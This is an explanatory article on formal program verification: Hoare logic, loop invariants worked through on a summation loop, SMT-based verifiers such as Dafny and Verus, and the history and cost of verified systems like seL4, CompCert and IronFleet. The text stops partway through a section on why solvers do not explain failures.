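# Proving software correct with annotations written by language models, and why formal verification was rarely used before

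## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets its specification, which is a precise statement, in logic, of what the program must do. Most software teams instead test a program by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. A proof covers every input that the specification covers, including those that nobody thought to try. Computer scientists have known how to construct such proofs since the 1960s, but for fifty years very few programmers did so. One common explanation is that the work was tedious, because the tools that check the proofs require someone to write logical statements into the code, and this was slow work for experts. Since about 2023, language models have been writing these statements too. How much difference this makes depends on what the statements do in a proof and what happens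 when one of them is wrong.

### Some inputs or all of them

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) used a circuit in a machine at his university to argue against testing as a way to show correctness. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but it had to get every one right because nobody could know in advance which would come up. Dijkstra concluded that no one can convincingly show a mechanism to be correct while treating it as a black box. One has to reason from its internal structure, and the same is true of programs.

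Here is a small one, which adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n−1 (the sign := means "becomes"):

```
s := 0;
i := 0;
while i < n {
    s := s + i;
    i := i + 1;
}
```

Suppose a loop adds the integers from 0 to n−1 to a variable s that starts at 0. It should leave s equal to n(n−1)/2. With n = 5 it computes 0+1+2+3+4 = 10, and with n = 100 it gives 4,950. Both results are right, and a tester might stop there. But with n = −3 the loop never runs, so s stays at 0, while the formula gives 6. The claim is therefore false for some inputs, and anyone who wants to prove it must first state which inputs it covers.

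### The Hoare triple

The usual notation for such a statement comes from Tony Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, though Alan Turing had attached assertions to a program as early as 1949, as Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, recounts. A Hoare triple, in today's form {P} Q {R}, consists of a precondition P, a piece of code Q and a postcondition R. It means that if P is true before Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. For the sum:

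{n ≥ 0} *the program* {2s = n(n−1)}

Doubling both sides keeps division out of the postcondition. The triple guarantees nothing when n = −3. It also doesn't guarantee that the program finishes, which has to be treated separately.

Hoare gave an axiom or a rule for each construct of a very simple language. The axiom for assignment works backwards. For a statement to be true after x := f, the same statement with f in place of x must be true beforehand. For example, if i ≤ n is to hold after i := i + 1, then i + 1 ≤ n must hold before it. Two assignments in a row require two substitutions, starting with the later assignment. For straight-line code, the method consists almost entirely of substituting backwards from the postcondition to the first line, which produces a formula about the inputs.

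This calculation doesn't work for a loop when the number of passes isn't known in advance. One could write out two copies of the loop body for n = 2 and three for n = 3, but the proof has to cover every n. That calls for mathematical induction, the only pattern of reasoning Dijkstra knew of that could handle loops.

Hoare's rule for loops packages the induction. Someone supplies a statement about the variables, the loop invariant. Suppose that one pass through the body, started with the invariant and the loop's condition both true, always ends with the invariant true again. Then the whole loop, started with the invariant true, can only end with the invariant still true and the loop's condition false. To connect this with a given precondition and postcondition, one has to prove three things:

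1. **Entry:** the invariant is true when execution first reaches the loop.
2. **Preservation:** if the invariant and the loop's condition are true before a pass, the invariant is true after it.
3. **Exit:** the invariant, together with the falsity of the loop's condition, implies the postcondition.

*Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012), a survey of the invariants of 21 algorithms, calls the first property initiation and the second consecution or inductiveness. An invariant with the second property is inductive. According to course notes from UT Dallas, it must be preserved even from states that the loop never visits. A statement can therefore be true on every pass of every run and still not be inductive.

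### The summation loop, proved

Substitution turns the three obligations into plain formulas. Write I(s, i) for the invariant, whatever it turns out to be. The two assignments before the loop set both variables to 0, and one pass replaces s by s + i and i by i + 1, which gives:

- Entry: n ≥ 0 implies I(0, 0).
- Preservation: I(s, i) and i < n together imply I(s + i, i + 1).
- Exit: I(s, i) and i ≥ n together imply 2s = n(n−1).

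These are the verification conditions, which contain no loop and no assignments. If all three are true for all integers s, i and n, the triple holds. We still have to find the loop invariant I.

A first try at an invariant might be s ≥ 0, which is true throughout the run because the loop only adds numbers that are zero or more. It holds on entry, but preservation requires that s ≥ 0 and i < n imply s + i ≥ 0, and this fails for s = 0, i = −1, n = 5. The real loop never reaches i = −1, but the formula doesn't exclude it. Adding i ≥ 0 to the invariant fixes this and makes it inductive. The invariant is still too weak to prove the postcondition because it doesn't relate s to i. When n = 2, i = 2 and s = 7, both parts of the invariant hold and the loop has ended, but the postcondition requires s to be 1.

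Furia and colleagues describe an invariant as a generalised form of the postcondition that becomes the postcondition again when the loop exits. The postcondition here is stated in terms of n. Partway through, the loop has added up the numbers below i, so replacing n with i gives a better invariant, 2s = i(i−1).

Entry requires 2·0 = 0·(−1), which is true. Preservation requires 2(s + i) = (i + 1)i, and the invariant delivers it:

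2(s + i) = 2s + 2i = i(i−1) + 2i = i² + i = (i + 1)i

So this candidate is inductive and has the right content, but the exit check still fails. The proof has to derive 2s = n(n−1) from 2s = i(i−1) and i ≥ n, and n = 2, i = 3, s = 3 is a counterexample, since 2s and i(i−1) are both 6 while n(n−1) is 2. Anyone reading the code can see that i increases by one and stops at n, so it cannot be 3 when n is 2, but nobody has written that fact down. *Loop Invariants*, a set of course notes from the University of Bristol, works through this same program and runs into the same problem.

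The remedy is to write it down. Let the invariant be 2s = i(i−1) and i ≤ n, and check again:

- Entry: 0 = 0, and 0 ≤ n. The second part is the precondition, and this is the only place where the proof uses it.
- Preservation: the equation goes through as before. Since i and n are whole numbers, i < n gives i + 1 ≤ n.
- Exit: i ≤ n and i ≥ n leave only i = n, and putting n for i turns 2s = i(i−1) into 2s = n(n−1).

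That completes the proof that the program, if it finishes, gives the right sum for every n ≥ 0. The added clause is easy to forget because it is obvious, and easy to get slightly wrong. If it were i < n, preservation would fail, because the last pass takes i from n−1 to n.

The proof needed only school algebra, and most of the effort went into finding the invariant. *Loop Invariants*, a set of 2025 course notes from the University of Maryland, calls this the only creative part of such a proof once the precondition and postcondition are fixed. Its method is to guess an invariant, check the three conditions, and use any failure to improve the guess. A stronger invariant lets the proof assume more at the start of each pass through the loop, but it also requires proving more at the end. The Bristol notes explain that finding loop invariants is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it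 for all programs.

### Does the loop ever end?

If we delete both lines of the loop's body, all three conditions still hold. Entry and exit are unaffected, and preservation is trivial because a pass through the loop changes nothing. But for any n above 0, the program now runs forever and computes nothing. The official guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives the same warning about a loop with an empty body.

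Proving that the loop ends takes another annotation, the termination measure (Furia and colleagues call it a loop variant). The Dafny tutorial *Termination* defines it as a value that becomes strictly smaller on each pass and cannot decrease forever. Here n − i works, and it adds two verification conditions. The first is that n − i is at least 0 whenever the loop's condition i < n is true, and the second is that n − (i + 1) is less than n − i. Both are immediate. If the loop's body were deleted, the second condition would become n − i < n − i, and the proof would fail, as it should. Logicians call the result total correctness when the proof includes a measure and partial correctness when it doesn't.

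Small changes in the code affect where the proof needs each condition. If the programmer had written "while i ≠ n", the exit condition would have given i = n directly, so that step would not have needed i ≤ n. The proof of termination would then have needed it, because i ≠ n alone does not keep the measure n − i from being negative.

### From annotated code to a solver

Nobody has to do these substitutions by hand. In Dafny's notation the program and its proof look like this:

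```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n - 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i - 1)
    invariant i <= n
    decreases n - i
  {
    s := s + i;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with "requires" and "ensures" are the precondition and postcondition, which together form the specification. The three lines under "while" are for the verifier and don't affect what the program computes. The tool calculates the verification conditions from this text and passes them to Z3, a solver that Microsoft developed. Dafny, Verus and Frama-C all work in roughly this way and are commonly called annotation-based verifiers.

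Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that takes a formula about things like integers and arrays and looks for values that make it true. To check that a formula is true for *all* values, the verification tool gives the solver its negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the original formula always holds. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page of the Z3 guide, proves a small theorem this way. If some values do satisfy the negation, they are a counterexample, as the lecture slides *Intro to SMT* show. For the failed exit condition above, the solver would look for integers with 2s = i(i−1), i ≥ n and 2s ≠ n(n−1), and one solution is n = 2, i = 3, s = 3.

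Levent Erkok ran this experiment in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.WeakestPreconditions.Sum* on a loop nearly identical to this one, which adds the numbers from 1 to n. SBV is a library that lets programs written in Haskell use SMT solvers. With the right invariant and measure, it reported total correctness. With the invariant "true", which gives no information, the solver returned a final state of n = 0, i = 0, s = 1. No run can produce that state, and Erkok concludes that the invariant has to exclude it by relating i to s. Erkok also notes that SBV can check an invariant but does not help find one.

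A solver can also answer "unknown", as course notes from the University of Waterloo illustrate. The summation loop's invariant multiplies i by i − 1, and according to a lecture from the Z3 project, integer arithmetic with such products is undecidable. Solvers can still handle easy cases, including Erkok's, but they are not guaranteed to handle others. When the solver gets stuck, the programmer can insert a helper assertion, an intermediate fact that breaks one hard step into two easier ones.

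Machine integers make this more common. The proof above treats s as a mathematical integer, which has no upper limit, but an unsigned 32-bit integer cannot hold the sum once n passes 92,682. *Loops and invariants*, from the guide to the Rust verifier Verus, proves a 32-bit version of Erkok's loop, whose body is two lines long. The proof needs a precondition that the final sum fits in 32 bits, which must be repeated as a loop invariant because Verus checks the loop separately from the function around it. It also needs an assertion inside the loop body that the next addition will not overflow, and that assertion relies on a lemma that the sum never decreases as n grows.

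An error message from such a tool is therefore ambiguous. The Dafny guide gives two main causes, which it says can be difficult to tell apart: the code may not match the specification, or the verifier may be unable to find a proof that exists. *Loop Invariants*, from the guide to Prusti, another Rust verifier, starts with a summation function that has a sensible formula as its postcondition but no invariant. Prusti reports that the postcondition might not hold.

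### Writing out the steps

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the user writes out the argument itself. Hoare's paper gives an idea of what that involves, using the example of division by repeated subtraction, a program the same size as the summation loop. The proof takes twelve numbered lines, each listed with the axiom, rule, lemma or earlier lines that justify it, and two of those lines rest on lemmas that need their own proofs. Hoare wrote that, like all formal proofs, it was "excessively tedious".

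A proof assistant checks such derivations step by step. For the summation loop, the user would state that a pass preserves the invariant and then give the reasoning: multiply out 2(s + i), replace 2s by i(i−1), and collect terms. Few people now write every line, since proof assistants have commands that fill in routine algebra. A small core program that accepts only valid steps still checks whatever a command produces. An SMT solver usually provides no such derivation to inspect. It reports that the negated formula has no solution, and the user trusts that a large and intricate piece of software is right.

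An annotation-based verifier needs only the invariants and an occasional helper assertion from the user, but when its search for a proof fails, the user has to guess what further hint would help. A proof assistant requires the user to write out much more of the argument, but it can check proofs that no solver would find unaided.

### Wrong annotations and wrong specifications

A proof is no less reliable if its annotations come from someone careless or dishonest, or from a program that strings symbols together at random. The verifier may assume an invariant at the start of a pass through the loop only because it must also prove the invariant on entry and at the end of every pass. The riskiest invariant to assume is "false", since everything follows from a falsehood. Preservation and exit then hold for any program and any postcondition, but entry fails because no state makes "false" true.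 When Erkok tried it, the solver rejected it at n = 0, i = 0, s = 0.

A less obvious case is s ≤ i. In the summation loop this is true when i is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so tests with n up to 3 would not expose it. Checking the preservation condition does expose it, because a pass that starts with s = 3 and i = 3 ends with s = 6 and i = 4.

Helper assertions and termination measures carry proof obligations in the same way. So if the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false condition, a bad annotation can make a proof fail but cannot make a false claim pass. Nobody therefore needs to know where an annotation came from. The exception is Dafny's "assume" statement, which the Maryland notes use in teaching examples. The verifier accepts the assumption without proof, so a false one can let any claim pass.

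The checker cannot tell whether the specification itself is right, because it has nothing to compare it with. The Dafny guide gives the example of a method for absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. A method that always returns 0 passes. Even if the body is correct, Dafny cannot prove that Abs(3) is 3 in code that calls the method, because it checks callers using only the method's specification, not its body. Similarly, if the summation loop's only postcondition were s ≥ 0, the one-line program s := 0 would meet it. Preconditions can also be wrong: if they require both n > 0 and n < 0, every program satisfies the triple, because no input meets them.

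A more ordinary mistake in a specification is to be off by one. Erkok's loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n and has the postcondition s = n(n+1)/2, while the loop here stops at n−1 and has n(n−1)/2. Both proofs are valid. A programmer who wanted Erkok's sum but wrote the other formula would get a valid proof of a program whose answer is too small by n. The checker cannot catch this because its only record of what the programmer wanted is the incorrect formula.

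## From paper proofs to whole verified systems, and the labour they took (1949–2017)

### Turing, Floyd and Hoare

Turing presented his program proof on 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. The talk began with a sum on paper, which Leroy reproduces: 1374 + 5906 + 6719 + 4337 + 7768 = 26104. Anyone who has only the answer must check it in one sitting, because each column carries into the next. If the paper also shows each column's total, the check splits into four small sums and a final addition, which can be done in any order. For the same reason, Turing wanted programmers to write down assertions about the machine's states.

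The example was a routine that computes n! (1 × 2 × … × n) using only additions, with an outer loop that counts with r and an inner loop that counts with s. To show that it stops, Turing used the quantity 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k, where k is a small number that marks the place in the routine. Each inner pass raises s, which lowers the second term. When r goes up by one, the first term drops by 2⁸⁰, which is more than the other two terms can rise together as long as the counters stay below 2⁴⁰.

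Turing's proof had a gap. In comments from 1984 that Leroy reprints, F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones point out that Turing's table of assertions never includes r ≤ n. The last step strictly needs this bound to get from "u is r! and r is at least n" to "u is n!". The summation loop's proof failed at first because it lacked a similar bound, i ≤ n. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre redid the routine in Why3, a modern annotation-based verifier, and included the missing r ≤ n bound in the outer loop's invariant.

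*Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) made the method systematic. Floyd attached a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart and gave a rule for each kind of box. The rule produces a verification condition linking the propositions on the arrows into the box to those on the arrows out. Floyd also saw that a person need not write every proposition. Given one at each entrance and at least one in every loop, a program could calculate the rest and try to prove the conditions. The programmer would be "merely tagging entrances and one edge in each innermost loop". Dafny divides the work in much the same way today, but the programmer's share has turned out to be more work than Floyd's "merely" suggested.

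Two years later Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text and made an economic case for it. Testing often took more than half the time of a programming project, and with machine time realistically priced, removing errors accounted for at least two thirds of the project's cost. Hoare also expected a proof to serve as documentation and to let a programmer replace any subroutine with another that meets the same specification. Hoare did not expect proofs of nontrivial programs to become widespread without much more powerful techniques, or to be easy even then, but thought the rising costs of error would eventually make them worthwhile. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled having expected no widespread industrial use before retirement, and there had been none when Hoare retired in 1999.

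### The objection that nobody reads the proofs

The best-known attack on program proving came ten years after Hoare's paper, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). Floyd had credited Alan Perlis as a source of the method. The three accepted that a long chain of formal logic could in principle establish a theorem, but denied that mathematicians come to believe theorems that way.

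De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year and ignore most of them. Published proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to. Opinion settled only when a third group produced another proof supporting the American result. De Millo and colleagues argue that a theorem becomes credible through what other mathematicians do with it over the years. They retell it in their own words, simplify and generalise it, and use it in other fields, where an error would eventually cause trouble.

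Proofs of programs don't get this treatment. They consist mostly of substitutions and simple algebra, but even a small program's proof can run to dozens of pages. De Millo and colleagues print one verification condition from a program for the fast Fourier transform, a dense block of set notation. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote of such proofs. Without readers, confidence in a proof can't grow gradually, so a programmer can only take it on faith or reject it.

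They added three objections that don't depend on boredom:

- **Requirements start out informal.** Somebody has to turn them into a formal specification, and no formal proof can cover that step. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates.
- **Real programs keep changing.** De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why proving a modified program should be easier than proving the original, or why a proof should carry over to a program that differs by one line.
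- **Big systems are not made of small algorithms.** By one estimate they cite, user interfaces and error messages make up more than half of the code in production systems, and nobody had a tidy specification for those.

The three also noted that nobody had yet verified a single working system. Pomerantz, a business manager, thanked them in a *Letter to the Editor* for explaining why not to look for such proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied less favourably in the same journal. In a later note on that reply, also titled *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport grants that they made some excellent observations. But he complains that they set up a choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and its most naive advocates, though he admits there were quite a few of the latter.

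### What a checking machine settles

De Millo and colleagues anticipated the objection that a machine could read the proofs, and gave two answers. The first was that nobody could build such a machine. Formal proofs of even simple statements can be impossibly long, and supporters of verification themselves doubted that a program could find proofs unsupervised. One group had proposed giving the verification conditions to teams of "grunt mathematicians" instead.

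The second answer supposed that the machine existed. A programmer feeds it a 300-line input/output package and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the code matches its specification, but not how the system behaves outside the limits of that specification. De Millo and colleagues also feared overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verification, had made no special provision for exceptions because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. In any case, De Millo and colleagues predicted that a program of realistic size would always contain a mistake, so the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

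Machine checking does answer the central argument. Mathematicians need colleagues to reread their proofs because people make mistakes in long derivations, and dull derivations get fewer careful readers. A proof checker applies the same rules at step 19,000 as at step 1. Human scrutiny then shifts from the proof to the checker, which everyone who uses a given proof assistant relies on. Many people therefore have a reason to look for its faults, which is the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues said was missing.

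A machine can check 20,000 lines of proof in minutes, but people still have to read the specification, and someone still has to write the proof and rewrite it when the program changes. In 1979 the three critics and the advocates of proof mostly agreed that people would have to do a great deal of tedious work, but they disagreed about whether it would be worth it.

### Reliable software without proof

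For the next seventeen years programmers went without proofs, and software improved anyway. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, treated this as a puzzle. Crude estimates put the error rate of delivered code at one to ten per thousand lines, and experts had predicted disaster as programs grew. Yet telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines. Donald MacKenzie analysed several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers and traced only about ten to software errors.

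Hoare credited ordinary engineering. Managers insisted on reviews before a project could move to its next phase. Testing worked better than theory suggested it could, because it mainly exposed weak methods and weak programmers, whom companies then moved to other work. Programmers also over-engineered by checking for cases that should never arise, restarting systems quickly after a failure, and writing "software audits", which scan a system's tables and reset anything suspicious. In one kind of system, these audits had lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months.

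Hoare compared debugging to swatting mosquitoes one at a time instead of draining the swamp. It seems to work because a few errors cause trouble at once, while a great many hardly ever do. In Hoare's rough calculation, if a typical remaining error would turn up once in 5,000 years and users of a large system still report a hundred new ones each year, the code must contain about half a million. Fixing all hundred every year would take a thousand years to reduce the total by a fifth, so past a certain point everyone is better off leaving the remaining errors alone.

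Proof had also helped indirectly. Programmers gave up unrestricted jumps from one part of a program to another and adopted strict data types, and Hoare argued that formal proof rules explained why these habits were good. For example, jumps make a program's proof more complicated.

The mosquito argument holds only when customers use software in stereotyped ways and so never reach most of its half a million errors. Attackers look for the unused paths. By 2009 Hoare had concluded that the software industry finally became interested in verification because of hackers, who exploit flaws that no reasonable test strategy could remove. Researchers had long expected a fatal accident or a lawsuit to create that interest. But when a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded with more testing, which was reasonable because a test that exercised the faulty code would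 have exposed the error. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, a later essay that borrows Hoare's title, Regehr saw no better way out of the cycle of releasing and patching than full verification of security properties. Regehr also called proofs about real software systems "almost unbelievably difficult" to produce.

### Three verified systems

By then, however, a few groups had produced some. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It passes messages between programs, divides up memory and decides which program may access what. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covers all the C except the 1,200 lines that start the machine. It is 200,000 lines long, all written by hand for the proof assistant Isabelle.

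The group's main theorem is functional correctness, which means that the C code can do only what an abstract specification of the kernel permits. Klein's slides, *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2016), include the scheduling part of this specification, which in effect lets the kernel switch to any active thread or to the idle thread. The C code can therefore choose by whatever method is fastest. On its own, this part would also permit a kernel that idles forever, much as the loose specification of absolute value permitted a method that always returns 0.

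Functional correctness rules out crashes from undefined behaviour, buffer overflows and code injection. It doesn't establish that the specified behaviour is what anyone wanted, so the group went on to prove further properties of the specification itself, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. These included integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that no program can learn data without permission. Both are much shorter to state than the specification, so a person can judge them more easily, and the functional correctness theorem extends them to the code. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can vouch for a long specification. The team also found the security properties much quicker to prove this way than directly on the C code, which counts against the claim that one proof never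 makes another easier.

*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, states that the original proof assumed the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. The team later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the machine code matches the C code. The hardware model still leaves out caches and time, so the proof doesn't rule out attacks that infer secrets from how long an operation takes.

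A programme of the US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 on an autonomous helicopter built by Boeing. A hired team of attackers received full control of a Linux system running on top of seL4 but could not break out of it to affect the flight. The same team had successfully attacked the earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. Klein and colleagues say that this doesn't prove security, but it does suggest that the theorem covers something attackers care about.

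CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine code. Its main theorem is that the machine code behaves as the C program does. Leroy, who led the work, reported in 2009 that it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq (now Rocq). About 14 per cent of those lines were the compiler, 10 per cent defined the meaning of the languages, and 76 per cent were proof.

In IronFleet, a 2015 project from Microsoft Research, Chris Hawblitzel and colleagues built two systems that run across several computers: a library for keeping copies of a service in sync and a store for looking up data. They proved that each system eventually answers and that its answers are correct. They worked in Dafny, which used an SMT solver to fill in many of the proof steps.

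| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | about 5,900 | about 32,000 | 5 | 3 |
| seL4 | 7,500 | 200,000 | 27 | 20 for the proof |
| IronFleet | about 5,100 | about 39,000 | 8 | 3.7 |

De Millo and colleagues imagined a package that needed 67 lines of proof for each line of code. They were roughly right about the size of a proof but wrong that nobody would ever finish one. The three ratios are hard to compare because a line of Coq or Dafny can do more than a line of C. The choice of tool can't fully explain the differences between them, because CompCert has the lowest ratio and was verified with a proof assistant.

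Trustworthy Systems estimates that seL4's design, documentation, code and proof took about 25 person-years in total. Klein and colleagues estimate that the initial proof took about 20 of those, over four years. Much of the proof work went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Lin's (2026) *Paper Notes*, a summary of the team's 2009 report, attributes about 11 person-years to the parts specific to seL4. Counting all 20 person-years, the team verified 7,500 lines of C at a rate of fewer than two lines per person per working day.

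Klein and colleagues judged this cheaper than the traditional certification of highly critical software, but about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering of embedded systems. In slides from 2016, Klein put the second factor at only two to three. The two estimates presumably rest on different assumptions about what to count, and neither came from building the same kernel twice.

### Where the labour went

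The invariants of a kernel are much harder to find than those of a summation loop. A microkernel's data structures refer to one another, and its optimisations rely on facts about the whole system, such as that a certain pointer never leads to memory already in use for something else. If the invariants omit such a fact, a proof about an apparently unrelated operation may fail. Adding the fact means proving that every operation in the kernel preserves it. Klein describes proof work as having more dead ends than programming. A partly finished proof is also not useful, because one cannot deliver a "95% proof".

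People then had to state the lemmas that connect the invariants to the code. In his slides, Klein counts 22,000 lemmas stated and 95,000 proved, in 500 files. He doesn't explain the difference there, but Isabelle's tools generate many routine lemmas automatically, which probably accounts for most of it. Even finding an existing lemma took skill. Klein quotes a colleague who found Isabelle easy to learn and microkernels not too bad, but found it hard to navigate half a million lines of proof.

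The word "tedious" best describes writing the individual steps. The team wrote its own proof commands to automate what another colleague called "donkey work". A third estimated having spent weeks in total waiting for Isabelle to recheck files, and would gladly have given up soundness temporarily for a faster response.

The effort spent on each kind of work is harder to estimate, because the team didn't record which proof each engineer was working on at any given moment. But it kept every version of every file, and Klein and colleagues used these versions in three studies of what affects the size of a proof and the effort it takes.

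1. **Specification and code.** For each function that the kernel offers to programs, they compared the length of its specification with the length of its C code. The two rose together in a nearly straight line, with a correlation of 0.92 for the abstract specification. A standard industrial measure of functionality, counted from the user manual, hardly predicted the length of the code at all.
2. **Proof and effort.** They divided the project into large pieces and compared the final length of each with the person-weeks it had taken. Again the relation was close to a straight line, and length accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in effort.
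3. **Statement and proof.** They measured the size of a lemma's statement by the number of distinct definitions it depends on, and compared this with the number of lines needed to prove it. Here the relation was quadratic: a statement twice as large needed about four times as much proof.

Together, the studies suggest that effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If so, a system ten times the size of seL4 would take about a hundred times the work, or 2,000 person-years, though this extrapolates well beyond the data. The three studies measured different things, and the third relation was much weaker unless the researchers discounted definitions that a lemma mentions but its proof never uses. When others looked for the same pattern across a whole public archive of Isabelle proofs, it held in only about 50 of some 200 entries, though software verifications were prominent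 among the best fits. A team can also avoid quadratic growth by splitting a system into parts with small specifications, which is a good reason to build a microkernel.

The second study is most relevant to the idea that tedium kept proofs rare. A linear relationship between effort and lines of proof could mean that much of the effort went into writing a large volume of proof, which a machine could do instead. But the relationship could also be linear if engineers spent most of their time working out what to prove and then wrote it down quickly, because a line count doesn't distinguish a clever invariant from a routine rewriting step.

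### Repairing proofs after changes

The original seL4 proof took from 2005 to 2009, and the team has maintained it ever since. In 2014 Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel*, described it as the only proof of its scale that anyone had kept current for almost a decade while the software changed. By the time of the three studies, the proof had tripled to more than 600,000 lines, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. Some of the growth came from new security theorems and the rest from new features and processors.

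So De Millo and colleagues were wrong to think that a proof could not be maintained as its program changed, but they were right that the changes would take a lot of work, as the delays in verifying seL4 for newer processors show. When Klein and colleagues wrote up their studies, seL4 already ran on the 64-bit Arm processors now common in phones, but without a proof for them. Proofcraft, a company that members of the original team founded to continue the work, announced proofs of functional correctness for these processors in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality on 21 August 2026 (Proofcraft 2026). It has started on the proof that a system on top of the kernel starts up correctly.

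New features have gone unverified for as long. By the time of the studies, the kernel already had real-time scheduling, which is for machines such as cars, where critical and less critical programs share a processor. Adding it affected much of the kernel's code and its interface. Proofcraft did not finish the functional correctness proof for that configuration until 29 June 2026, and then only for RISC-V, another family of processors. The proof has yet to be ported to 64-bit Arm.

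The existing proof sometimes limited what developers could do with the kernel. The proof of confidentiality, which shows that programs cannot spy on one another, used to require a fixed timetable compiled into the kernel. This gave each group of programs the same slices of time for as long as the system ran. A virtual machine might need long slices while starting up and short ones afterwards, and developers could not provide both. In June 2026 Proofcraft delivered a version of the kernel that can switch between timetables, which meant changing the code and then the proof.

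## Automatic provers and the annotations they left to programmers (2000–2024)

While the seL4 team wrote its proof by hand, other researchers were getting solvers to find most of the steps. According to Leino's 2010 paper *Dafny*, people used proof assistants, which took a lot of expertise, to prove that a program did everything its specification required, while those who wanted automation used SMT solvers but settled for finding likely bugs.

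ESC/Java, which Compaq researchers released around 2000, was a bug finder that by default examined only the first pass or so through each loop. This spared programmers from writing loop invariants, but it could miss errors in later passes. Its solver, Simplify, handled only the kinds of formula that program verifiers produce. Verifiers later switched to general-purpose SMT solvers, largely for speed. But these solvers kept Simplify's method of handling statements that begin "for all", as *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) recounts, and that method causes much of the trouble with today's verifiers.

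Spec#, Microsoft's extension of C#, and Frama-C, a French toolset for C, let programmers attach specifications to ordinary code and send the resulting conditions to a solver. Rustan Leino, who had worked on both ESC/Java and Spec#, released Dafny in 2009 to prove full correctness in this way. One early test was the Schorr–Waite algorithm, which temporarily reverses a program's pointers to mark all the memory it can still reach. Dafny verified it in under five seconds, and the user never had to deal with the solver directly. *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool of the same name that does the same for Rust programs. Its users also write specifications and proofs in Rust, and the tool erases them before compiling the program.

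Leino was careful to call this automatic but not effortless, because the programmer still had to write the annotations.

### What was left to write

Every loop still needed an invariant. This loop, adapted from an example by Shah and colleagues, finds a number at least as large as every element of an array (the arrow ==> means "implies"):

```
while i < a.Length
  invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
  invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= ub
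{
  if a[i] > ub { ub := a[i]; }
  i := i + 1;
}
```

The second invariant covers the elements the loop has already visited. Unlike the summation loop's invariant, it describes many positions at once, as most invariants about arrays do.

Helper assertions fill gaps that are often embarrassingly small. One Dafny user wrote a method that takes a percentage of a price, with the postcondition that the result is not negative. Dafny rejected it until someone added the first of these lines:

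```
assert x >= 0.0 && factor >= 0.0 ==> x * factor >= 0.0;
res := x * factor;
```

The solver had not proved that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Products of variables, like the one in the summation loop's invariant, are hard for solvers.

Termination measures are usually short, and Dafny guesses many of them. When one number isn't enough, the programmer can give a list, which Dafny compares in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. A recursive Dafny version of Turing's factorial routine could use such a list instead of the large powers of 2:

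```
decreases n - r, r - s
```

Some facts need a proof of their own, and the programmer states them as lemmas. Lattuada and colleagues verify a function that computes Fibonacci numbers in 64-bit integers. To show that no intermediate sum overflows, the proof needs the fact that the Fibonacci sequence never decreases. That takes induction, which the solver cannot generate, so the programmer writes the induction as a recursive function. In Dafny's notation, a shortened version looks like this:

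```
lemma FibGrows(i: nat, j: nat)
  requires i <= j
  ensures fib(i) <= fib(j)
  decreases j - i
{
  if i < j { FibGrows(i, j - 1); }
}
```

The recursive call serves as the induction hypothesis. The measure prevents the lemma from calling itself forever, which would make the proof circular.

Finally, the programmer has to specify what memory each method may change. Otherwise, the prover would have to allow for changes to any memory after every call.

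```
method Tick()
  modifies this
  ensures y == old(y)
{
  x := x + 1;
}
```

Dafny's permission covers a whole object, so "modifies this" allows changes to y as well as x, and the postcondition has to state that y is unchanged. For a linked list, the programmer also has to track which objects belong to the list and show that no outside pointer leads into it. Verus avoids much of this work because the Rust compiler already guarantees that while one part of a program can change a piece of memory, no other part can access it.

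### Why the solver doesn't explain a failure

Verus checks that a pass through the array loop preserves the loop's invariant by sending the solver a query about 6,000 lines long, mostly axioms about vectors and other standard types. Shah and colleagues print a simplified version that fits on half a page.

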